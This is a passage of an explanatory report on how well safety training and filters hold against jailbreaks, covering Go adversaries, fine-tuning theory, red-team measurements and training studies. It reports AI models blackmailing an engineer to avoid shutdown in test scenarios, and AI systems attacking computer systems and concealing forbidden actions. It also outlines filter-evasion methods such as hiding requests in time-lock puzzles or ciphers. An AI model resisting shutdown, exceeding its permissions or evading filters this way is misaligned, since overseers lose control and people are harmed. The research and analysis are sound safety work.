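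The adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits, yet amateurs could beat the adversary easily. The adversary used a trick now called the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. People can learn to carry out the attack, and novices can easily learn to defend against it. The attack also works against several other superhuman Go programs.

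Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For each, they trained new adversaries against the defended program:

| Defence | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from cyclic positions, December 2023 version | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training from cyclic positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
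| Training from cyclic positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer in place of the convolutional network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence in December 2022, by starting some of the games KataGo played against itself from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. These made up 0.08% of its self-play games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary. But when researchers trained that adversary further against the new KataGo, it learned a slightly different version of the attack and won again.

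One new adversary uses the gift attack, which exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could take one back at once, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that move, and KataGo loses a large group. KataGo's network is told which moves this rule forbids, so missing information doesn't explain the mistake. Training the adversary took only 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and a newer cyclic attack to the training, but the version from that May still lost most of its games to a different cyclic adversary.

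The first defence may have been too weak, because its training games included so few attack positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained KataGo much more heavily against attacks. They alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The latest adversary supplied 18% of KataGo's training games. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against in nearly every game, as long as it searched at least a little. But the adversary from the final round, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won up to 90% of its games, and still won 42% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

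A fairer test of the second defence is an adversary that took no part in the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues trained one with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, and it found another cyclic attack. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. At 4,096 visits, the adversary won only 4% and stopped improving. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at such high visit counts. The training therefore made attacks harder, especially when KataGo had time to search.

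The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. Convolutional networks process the board in small neighbourhoods, which might explain why KataGo misjudges long rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, until it played at the level of top professionals. It still lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. In 2024, other researchers tested a combination of convolutional network and transformer, which handled cyclic positions better but remained vulnerable.

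Most of these attacks were versions of one failure mode. Some used a longer ring or a smaller group inside it, but people found each version about equally easy to answer. KataGo had trained on many examples and still hadn't learned the general rule that a ring of stones can be captured. This is the kind of failure we would expect if LeCun's argument is right, and neither a shortage of training games nor doubt about the right answer can explain it here.

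The results don't prove that more training would fail too. Defending against any one fixed adversary took little computation, and over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways to find varied attacks, possibly including latent adversarial training, could let a program learn from many more of them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while attackers are still studying it, since every adversary in these experiments practised on a fixed copy of its opponent.

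## Why can preference-based fine-tuning leave bad answers within reach?

KataGo learned from wins and losses, but chatbot developers often have only people's preferences to train on. Fine-tuning on preferences makes answers more or less likely without ruling any out.

### What the penalty leaves in place

Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the original model. Rafailov and colleagues derive the exact solution. For a prompt x, the best possible model gives answer y with probability

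$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why nothing does better, solve the formula for the reward and put the result into the objective. The original model's probabilities cancel, which leaves

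$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

Training can't change the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two models agree, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is designed to reach the same solution.

Suppose the original model gives a bad answer to some prompt with probability 0.001 and a good answer otherwise. If the good answer scores 10 points higher and β is 1, the odds of the bad answer shrink by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Its probability falls to about 4.5 in 100 million, and someone repeating the prompt would need about 15 million attempts for an even chance of seeing it. If both answers get the same score, the probability stays at 0.001, and about 700 attempts give an even chance. If the reward model wrongly scores the bad answer 3 points higher, its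 probability rises to about 2%.

An attacker can also look for prompts where the original model was already likely to misbehave. If it gave the bad answer half the time, the same 10-point gap leaves a probability of 4.5 in 100,000, a thousand times higher than in the previous example.

The formula also gives a more precise version of LeCun's claim that nothing controls the answer to an unfamiliar prompt. If the reward model scores every answer to a prompt equally, the ideal fine-tuned model answers as the original model would. That is often good enough for ordinary questions, because the original model learned from a vast amount of text, but it may not be for dangerous requests, because some of that text was dangerous. The formula treats every prompt separately. In practice, developers train on a limited set of prompts, and each update changes weights that the model uses for all prompts,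 so a bad answer to a prompt outside the set may become more or less likely.

Language models turn internal scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero, whatever their training, so showing that fine-tuning leaves every answer possible is a weak result by itself. The risk depends on how small a bad answer's probability becomes, and on which prompts. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, the bad answer in the example would have a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁷, and nobody would ever see it.

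### Coverage in preference-learning theory

A reward gap is reliable only for answers similar to those people compared. In preference-learning theory, coverage means how well the comparisons represent the answers a trained model might give. This meaning is narrower than the one used so far because it concerns new answers to a given set of prompts, not new prompts.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the original model writes the answers that people compare. They define global coverage as a limit C on how much more likely any answer can become:

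$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C \quad\text{for every model } \pi \text{ that training could produce.}$$

Global coverage requires that no trained model can give any answer more than C times as often as the original model does. If the original gives an answer once in a million times and a trained model could give it every time, C is at least a million. Local coverage requires such a limit only for models that stay within a certain divergence of the original. Song and colleagues prove that DPO on a fixed set of comparisons needs global coverage, while reinforcement learning on answers the model generates during training needs only local coverage.

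Suppose the original model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C. Annotators therefore only compare A with B, and they prefer A 60% of the time. With β at 1, the ideal model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. But DPO's loss depends only on how far training has raised A relative to B, so a model that gives A 6% of the time, B 4% and C 90% has the same loss. Song and colleagues prove that a similar failure can occur even when DPO also gets the overall level of the rewards for A and B nearly right. In that case, an error of 0.1 in those rewards can move about 10% of the probability to C.

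Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model writes new answers during training. If C had any chance of appearing among them, the penalty would be infinite, because the original model never gave that answer. More generally, the divergence can't exceed 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. With scores between −5 and 5 and β at 1, the limit is 10. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this limits only an average, and that a single rare answer can still become enormously more likely.

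A hybrid method adds a penalty on fresh, unlabelled answers to ordinary DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%.

Fresh answers also make learning faster. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 overview, points out that good answers missing from a fixed dataset give the model no training signal. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a probability of one in 1,000. A thousand pairs of answers will contain it about twice. If training on them raises its probability to 10%, the next thousand pairs will contain it about 200 times. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that reducing the error in a model's parameters to ε can take on the order of C/ε² comparisons from a fixed dataset, where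 C again measures coverage, but only on the order of C log(1/ε) when the model learns in rounds from fresh answers. At ε = 0.01, that is 10,000C versus about 5C. The proof covers a simple class of models and assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so these numbers don't carry over to real chatbots.

Broad data doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO, even with unlimited comparisons, learns either the desired behaviour or its opposite, depending on how often annotators compare each pair of answers.

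On the other hand, a model can sometimes learn the right thing about an answer that nobody compared. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, the model represents each of three answers by two features, and the second answer lies halfway between the others. Suppose all three start out equally likely and annotators prefer the second to the first by one point. A model that has to give similar scores to similar answers will score the third higher still. The third answer's probability rises from 33% to 67%, while the second's falls to 24%, even though annotators preferred it in every comparison. Researchers have also seen DPO lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers in practice. Whether this kind of generalization helps depends on whether the features reflect what people care about.

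*Ultra-DPO* (2026) notes that learning from fresh answers closes the coverage gap but does not correct any mistakes made by the judge that labels them. These theories also assume that prompts keep coming from the same source, so their guarantees don't cover prompts that an attacker has designed to differ from those in training.

### Prompts that make a rare behaviour likely

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions such prompts always exist. They treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved writer, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one:

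$$P(\text{text})=\alpha\,P_{\text{bad}}(\text{text})+(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{good}}(\text{text}).$$

A prompt shifts the balance between the two. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the bad writer supplies the next sentence are the original odds multiplied by P_bad(prompt)/P_good(prompt). If each sentence of the prompt is typically e^κ times likelier to come from the bad writer, the odds grow by that factor with every sentence. The number of sentences needed is at most

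$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right),$$

where ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to the bad writer's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Experiments on Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for κ. The bad writer's weight, α, would be between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. With ε at 0.01, the formula still gives a prompt of about one to seven sentences. Making the weight a million times smaller would add fewer than three sentences.

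To test this, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave disagreeably and fed its sentences to the original model. The original began behaving badly after about three sentences, as the theory predicted, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that κ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out, though this is still a conjecture.

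The main assumption is that the bad writer stays bad, and distinguishable from the good one, after every prompt. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, but the parts need not have these properties. If a chatbot has learned to answer hostile text with a refusal, hostile text is also evidence for the writer that refuses. Wolf and colleagues find something similar in conversations, where the model's own polite replies shift the odds back toward the good writer, so the attacker has to write more.

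Their main theorem shows only that a harmful prompt exists. In an appendix, they prove that most sufficiently long prompts sampled from the bad writer will work, so anyone who can sample from it can easily find one. Attackers can't extract that writer from a model, but they can imitate it by fine-tuning a copy of an open-weight model, as the researchers did. That copy would already give attackers bad answers, so the method is mainly useful if the prompts also work on a model whose weights they don't have. Neither theorem implies that ordinary prompts often lead to bad answers.

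Limiting prompt length is a weak protection according to the formula, since a few sentences may be enough to elicit a bad answer. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the best behaved adds at most about one and a half sentences to the prompt length guaranteed to be enough. Wolf and colleagues recommend controlling the model's internal representations while it runs, a method their theorem doesn't cover.

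### Changing the wording of a request

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) split a prompt into a concept, such as making a bomb, and a query, such as "tell me how to" or a story that asks a character to explain it. The attacker may change only the query. They assume that a harmful concept has a fixed set of possible answers, nearly all of which are either harmful or safe, and that fine-tuning doesn't remove the harmful ones. A jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a small threshold p.

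The model's probabilities for n possible answers are a point in a space with n − 1 dimensions. Fine-tuning tries to move this point into a safe zone, and the attacker can move it back by up to a distance ε. Su and colleagues adapt the proof that Shafahi and colleagues used for images, and show that the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least

$$1-\gamma_s\,\big(1-\Phi(a_\varepsilon)\big).$$

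The factor 1 − Φ(a_ε) limits the share of the space that is out of the attacker's reach, and γ_s measures how strongly fine-tuning concentrates models there. With 1,000 possible answers, half of them harmful, and a threshold of 1%, the safe zone is about one part in 10⁷⁰³ of the space, so a model whose probabilities were chosen uniformly at random would almost certainly be unsafe.

But fine-tuning doesn't choose models at random. A model that nearly always refuses is in that tiny zone, and if fine-tuning reliably puts models there, γ_s is so large that the guarantee disappears. The guarantee from the inevitability theorem for images also disappears when pictures of one class are concentrated in a small region. The language-model theorem also assumes that the attacker can find wordings that shift the probabilities towards harm, so it doesn't show that finding them is easy, or how often ordinary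 users would come across one.

Su and colleagues' proposed fix, E-RLHF, changes the penalty. For a harmful prompt, ordinary fine-tuning penalises the model for moving away from the original model's answers to that same prompt. E-RLHF uses the original model's answers to a safer version of the prompt instead, for example one that begins with a reminder to follow ethical standards. If x_s is the safer version, the best possible model becomes

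$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_s)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reminder lowers the original probability of a bad answer from 0.001 to 0.00001, the bad answer keeps that lower probability even where the reward model scores the answers equally.

They applied the fix to DPO and tested the result with direct requests and ten kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 requests from a second set, AdvBench. The model's score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10. The results depended a good deal on which of four reminders they used. One left the HarmBench rate at 41.9% and slightly raised the AdvBench rate. Adding the reminder to harmless training prompts as well generally made the model less safe than adding it only to harmful ones.

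The penalty therefore explains some of the remaining failures, but most attacks that worked before the fix still worked after it. The fix also requires developers to identify harmful prompts during training. Su and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label them, and a disguised request that it mislabelled as harmless would have kept the ordinary penalty.

### Choosing among a model's answers

Developers often put filters around a fine-tuned model to remove the harm that fine-tuning leaves behind. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) call fine-tuning support-preserving if every answer that was possible before is still possible afterwards, as in the formula for π*. They argue that a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt must let some harmful answers through.

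The argument works only if the filter must return one of the model's own answers. A filter that may refuse can reduce harm to zero by refusing everything, so in practice the limit on reducing harm is how many harmless requests a developer is willing to refuse.

The researchers also measured how often harmful answers got through. They used cybersecurity prompts with innocent framing and unsafe prompts from a public dataset. The filter that worked best overall sampled several answers and returned the one that looked least risky according to a keyword score:

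| Model | Harmful answers with 1 query | With 16 queries | With 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues describe this as a plateau above zero. The evidence for a plateau is reasonable for the smallest model but thin for the largest. The largest model's rate halved when the budget grew 16-fold, and a steady decline at that pace would have brought it to 8.5% at 64 queries, close to the measured 9%.

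The theorem doesn't explain rates this high. If each of the smallest model's answers were independently harmful with probability 42%, all 64 would be harmful for about one in 10²⁴ prompts, and a perfect filter would almost always find a safe one. The remaining 26% must come from prompts that nearly always produce harmful answers, or from the filter failing to recognise safe ones. Dutt and colleagues report that many of the harmful answers that passed the filter had an educational framing that the keyword score missed. They also labelled harm with a keyword rule, without human checks, so some of the measured failures may be labelling errors.

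Unlike the theorems, these measurements are about frequency, but only on prompts chosen to elicit harm. A defender can reply that a better classifier that is allowed to refuse would do much better than a keyword score. Dutt and colleagues say their results don't show that alignment is impossible.

### Filters weaker than the model

Even a good classifier may fail if it has less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve.

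A standard puzzle asks for the remainder when

$$r^{\,2^t}$$

is divided by n, the product of two secret primes. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to square r again and again, t times in a row, and extra processors don't help. Whoever made the puzzle can take a shortcut. With primes 7 and 11, n is 77. If r is 2 and t is 10, the solver needs ten squarings. The maker can replace the exponent 2¹⁰, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4. The answer is 2⁴ = 16, the same result that the ten squarings give. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the difference in effort is enormous.

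The attack hides a harmful request in innocent-looking text:

1. The attacker encrypts the request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker runs a small model that writes innocent prompts, but supplies these digits in place of the random numbers. The result reads like any other innocent prompt.
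3. The target model works out which digits produced the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution it can't distinguish the digits from random ones, so it can block the harmful prompt only by blocking innocent prompts too.

The proof assumes that such puzzles have no fast solution, which is widely believed but unproven. Harmful prompts are easy to produce for the model in the proof, but the researchers built that model to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and they concede that this behaviour is contrived. The theorem doesn't show that any chatbot in use behaves this way, or that such prompts are common.

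A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. In this case, the harmful content is locked inside an ordinary-looking answer and does damage only once something in the outside world unlocks it. This is a problem for answers whose consequences are hard to predict, such as a complicated business plan, but not for bomb instructions, which have to be readable to be useful.

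Simpler attacks exploit the same weakness without any cryptography. If a chatbot can read a cipher, a rare language or a word drawn in keyboard characters and its filter can't, an attacker can write a request in that form to get it past the filter. Developers can respond with a filter that reads as well as the chatbot does, or one that has access to the chatbot's internal representations. The theorem about prompts covers neither kind of filter. Ball and colleagues object that anyone who had a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead of the model. That would save computation, but keeping both forces an attacker to find a prompt that gets past both.

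## How well does safety training hold on prompts it never saw?

The theorems about fine-tuning show that harmful prompts can exist, but not how much work it takes to find one. Red teams measure this by attacking the chatbots people use. They are most interested in universal jailbreaks, each of which gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with the leading AI companies, Xander Davies compares them to recipes for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information.

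### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested leading AI systems since November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, AISI reports finding a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked. The jailbroken systems' forbidden answers were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

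The effort needed to jailbreak some systems has risen sharply. AISI compared attempts to get help with biological misuse from two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

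The 40-fold difference comes from a single pair of systems, tested in one of the areas that developers defend most heavily, so it isn't a general rate of progress. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find still worked on some other recent systems. Even a well-defended system was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak at all.

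More capable models weren't clearly harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into safeguards.

LeCun is right that every system has a weakness. But the effort needed to find it matters, because many people who would use a ten-minute jailbreak can't do the day of expert work needed to find a new one. This protection weakens if an expert publishes the jailbreak, since others can then copy it until the developer responds.

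### What a jailbreak costs

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured this effort in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built attacks by combining known techniques, most of them from public sources. There were more than 100 million valid combinations. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

Timm and colleagues ran all 1,500 attacks on four leading models, with harmful requests in five areas: biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyberattacks. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others. They tested the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests for that area, and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

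| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, the cost for Grok fell to $24 for an attacker interested only in cyberattacks. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are useful for comparing models, but they aren't market prices.

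The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound that depends on how many attacks the researchers tried. If 0.3% of the 100 million combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time, so the random search can't rule out some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's attacks are better evidence. More than three quarters of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok and nearly half were for Gemini, but none were for the other two models.

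Timm and colleagues describe their test as a minimum standard because it leaves out attacks that adjust to the model's replies. Such attacks can be much stronger than fixed ones, as the re-evaluation of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's image classifier showed. A model that fails the test is easy to break, but an attacker who studies a model that passes may still break it, as happened to every system in AISI's tests.

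The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. People labelled 600 of the answers, and the automated judge missed 23.6% of the ones they labelled as successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If these error rates applied equally to every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. However, the researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some of the jailbreaks may be less useful to an attacker than they look.

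Grok 4.5 was better protected than Grok 4.3 against jailbreaks in biology, but the protection did not extend to the same kinds of attack on other subjects. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the expert found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

### The repair of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the preceding weeks, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak.

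Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the model. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

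Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that such a finding shouldn't lead to the recall of a widely used model. It suspected that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect successful attacks quickly.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's tests of the bypass, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and found both extraordinarily strong.

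The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (also reported by Bove, 2026, in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

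This repair shows that a developer can close a known gap within weeks. It provides little evidence about unknown gaps, because the 99% applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. An outside team also found a bypass soon after release, despite thousands of hours of prior testing. Casper expected red teams to leave gaps of this kind.

The repair also made Fable 5 less useful, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. If one coding request in 100,000 were an attack, a classifier that caught every attack but also flagged 1% of harmless requests would block about 1,000 harmless requests for each attack. If each new repair widened what the classifier blocks, the model would eventually be of little use to programmers.

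Some of this caution is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that only slightly exceeds the limit gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic considers the jailbreaks reported up to that point to be minor in this sense. The margin resembles spare strength in structural engineering, an idea Casper borrows. It can help against techniques nobody foresaw, but not against a universal jailbreak, which gets past the margin altogether.

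Developers can also try to find more failures before attackers do. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report them. It then built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those from bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October. An automated search can run continuously and supply many more training examples, but it may still miss methods unlike those it has learned to use.

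### Training, classifiers and monitoring

Fable 5's repair concerned a classifier, so it isn't evidence of whether the model's own training covers new prompts. Most measurements of jailbreak resistance have the same problem. A leading chatbot usually combines a model trained to refuse dangerous requests with classifiers that check its prompts and answers, and with later monitoring for misuse. AISI and FAR.AI attacked such systems as a whole, so any of these layers may have stopped a prompt that failed.

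Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its current type of classifier in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent that July. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after the model returned, so the model's new classifier and wide safety margin probably contributed to its result.

Monitoring adds protection that training cannot. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to study jailbreaks and stop attackers who succeed. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts may be noticed before one works. If a dangerous request takes a long series of answers, the company may also be able to intervene partway through.

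Models with published weights lack most of this protection. Anyone who downloads one can switch off its classifiers and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't repair the copies. AISI saw much less progress on these models. This suggests that classifiers and monitoring explain a good deal of the progress elsewhere, but the comparison is imperfect because an attacker with the weights can also retrain the model. A cleaner test would be to attack the same hosted model with its classifiers on and then off.

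### Training on advice changes what an agent does

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, a model working as an agent with access to a company's emails sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of these models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools.

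The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different collections of text. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
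| Similar dilemmas, with answers that explain the reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

After training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the test, the model still misbehaved about two thirds as often as before. Training on answers that also explained why the action was wrong worked much better. These explanations were part of the visible answer because the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning.

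In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model, which has no tools, only suggests what to do. The training therefore differed from the test in both format and the model's role, yet it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test.

The model trained on the advice also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, ahead of models trained on either amount of test-like dilemmas. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on them.

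The benefit depends on more than the choice of topic. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large collection of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the texts weren't written about the test situations. In separate experiments, the benefit of training on constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

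Some researchers suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on behaviour learned from its original training text, including stories about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The formula for the ideal fine-tuned model also fits, because it keeps the original model's behaviour wherever the reward model has no preference. If the explanation is right, training on better stories would improve the behaviour the model falls back on.

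These results contradict the strong form of LeCun's premise, that nothing controls a model's behaviour away from its training examples. A small amount of advice changed what the model did in a quite different kind of task. But nobody searched for prompts that would make the trained models fail, so the results don't measure resistance to attack. A model that misbehaves in 1% of fixed dilemmas might still misbehave reliably when given a prompt designed to make it do so.

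The researchers also tried many versions of their training data and compared them on the same three dilemmas, so the best version may look somewhat better than it is. The broader assessment is less affected, but it also covers only a limited set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out other situations in which Claude would cause harm.

### Evidence that alignment training often stays narrow

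Seven months later, Jack Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also noted that Claude and other AI systems had recently attacked real people's computer systems and tried to conceal actions they weren't allowed to take. The two assessments are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had found both narrow and broad effects depending on what the model learned from.

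OpenAI had less success with training on documents. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs after its initial training. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model do worse on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document made little difference. Anthropic's results may have lasted because its documents described a particular character in detail, or because it followed them with different training. OpenAI limits its conclusion to the model it tested and hopes that other versions of the method will generalize better.

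Refusing harmful requests doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested three models trained to follow written principles. They answered at most 1.4% of the prompts in a test of harmful requests, but on a separate set of questions, 15% to 40.5% of their answers showed subtle misalignment, compared with 1% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. None of the three models showed the most serious kind of misalignment, and the subtle kind includes answers flagged only as politically sensitive, so the difference may look worse than it is.

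The most direct evidence that jailbreak training carries over to unseen prompts comes from methods that AI agents devised. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and tried to improve its scores on public safety tests.

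The best methods also reduced failures on a test that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The results do come from testing on something left out of training, but a fixed set of attacks is easier to withstand than an attacker who studies the repaired model. Anthropic notes that the study didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

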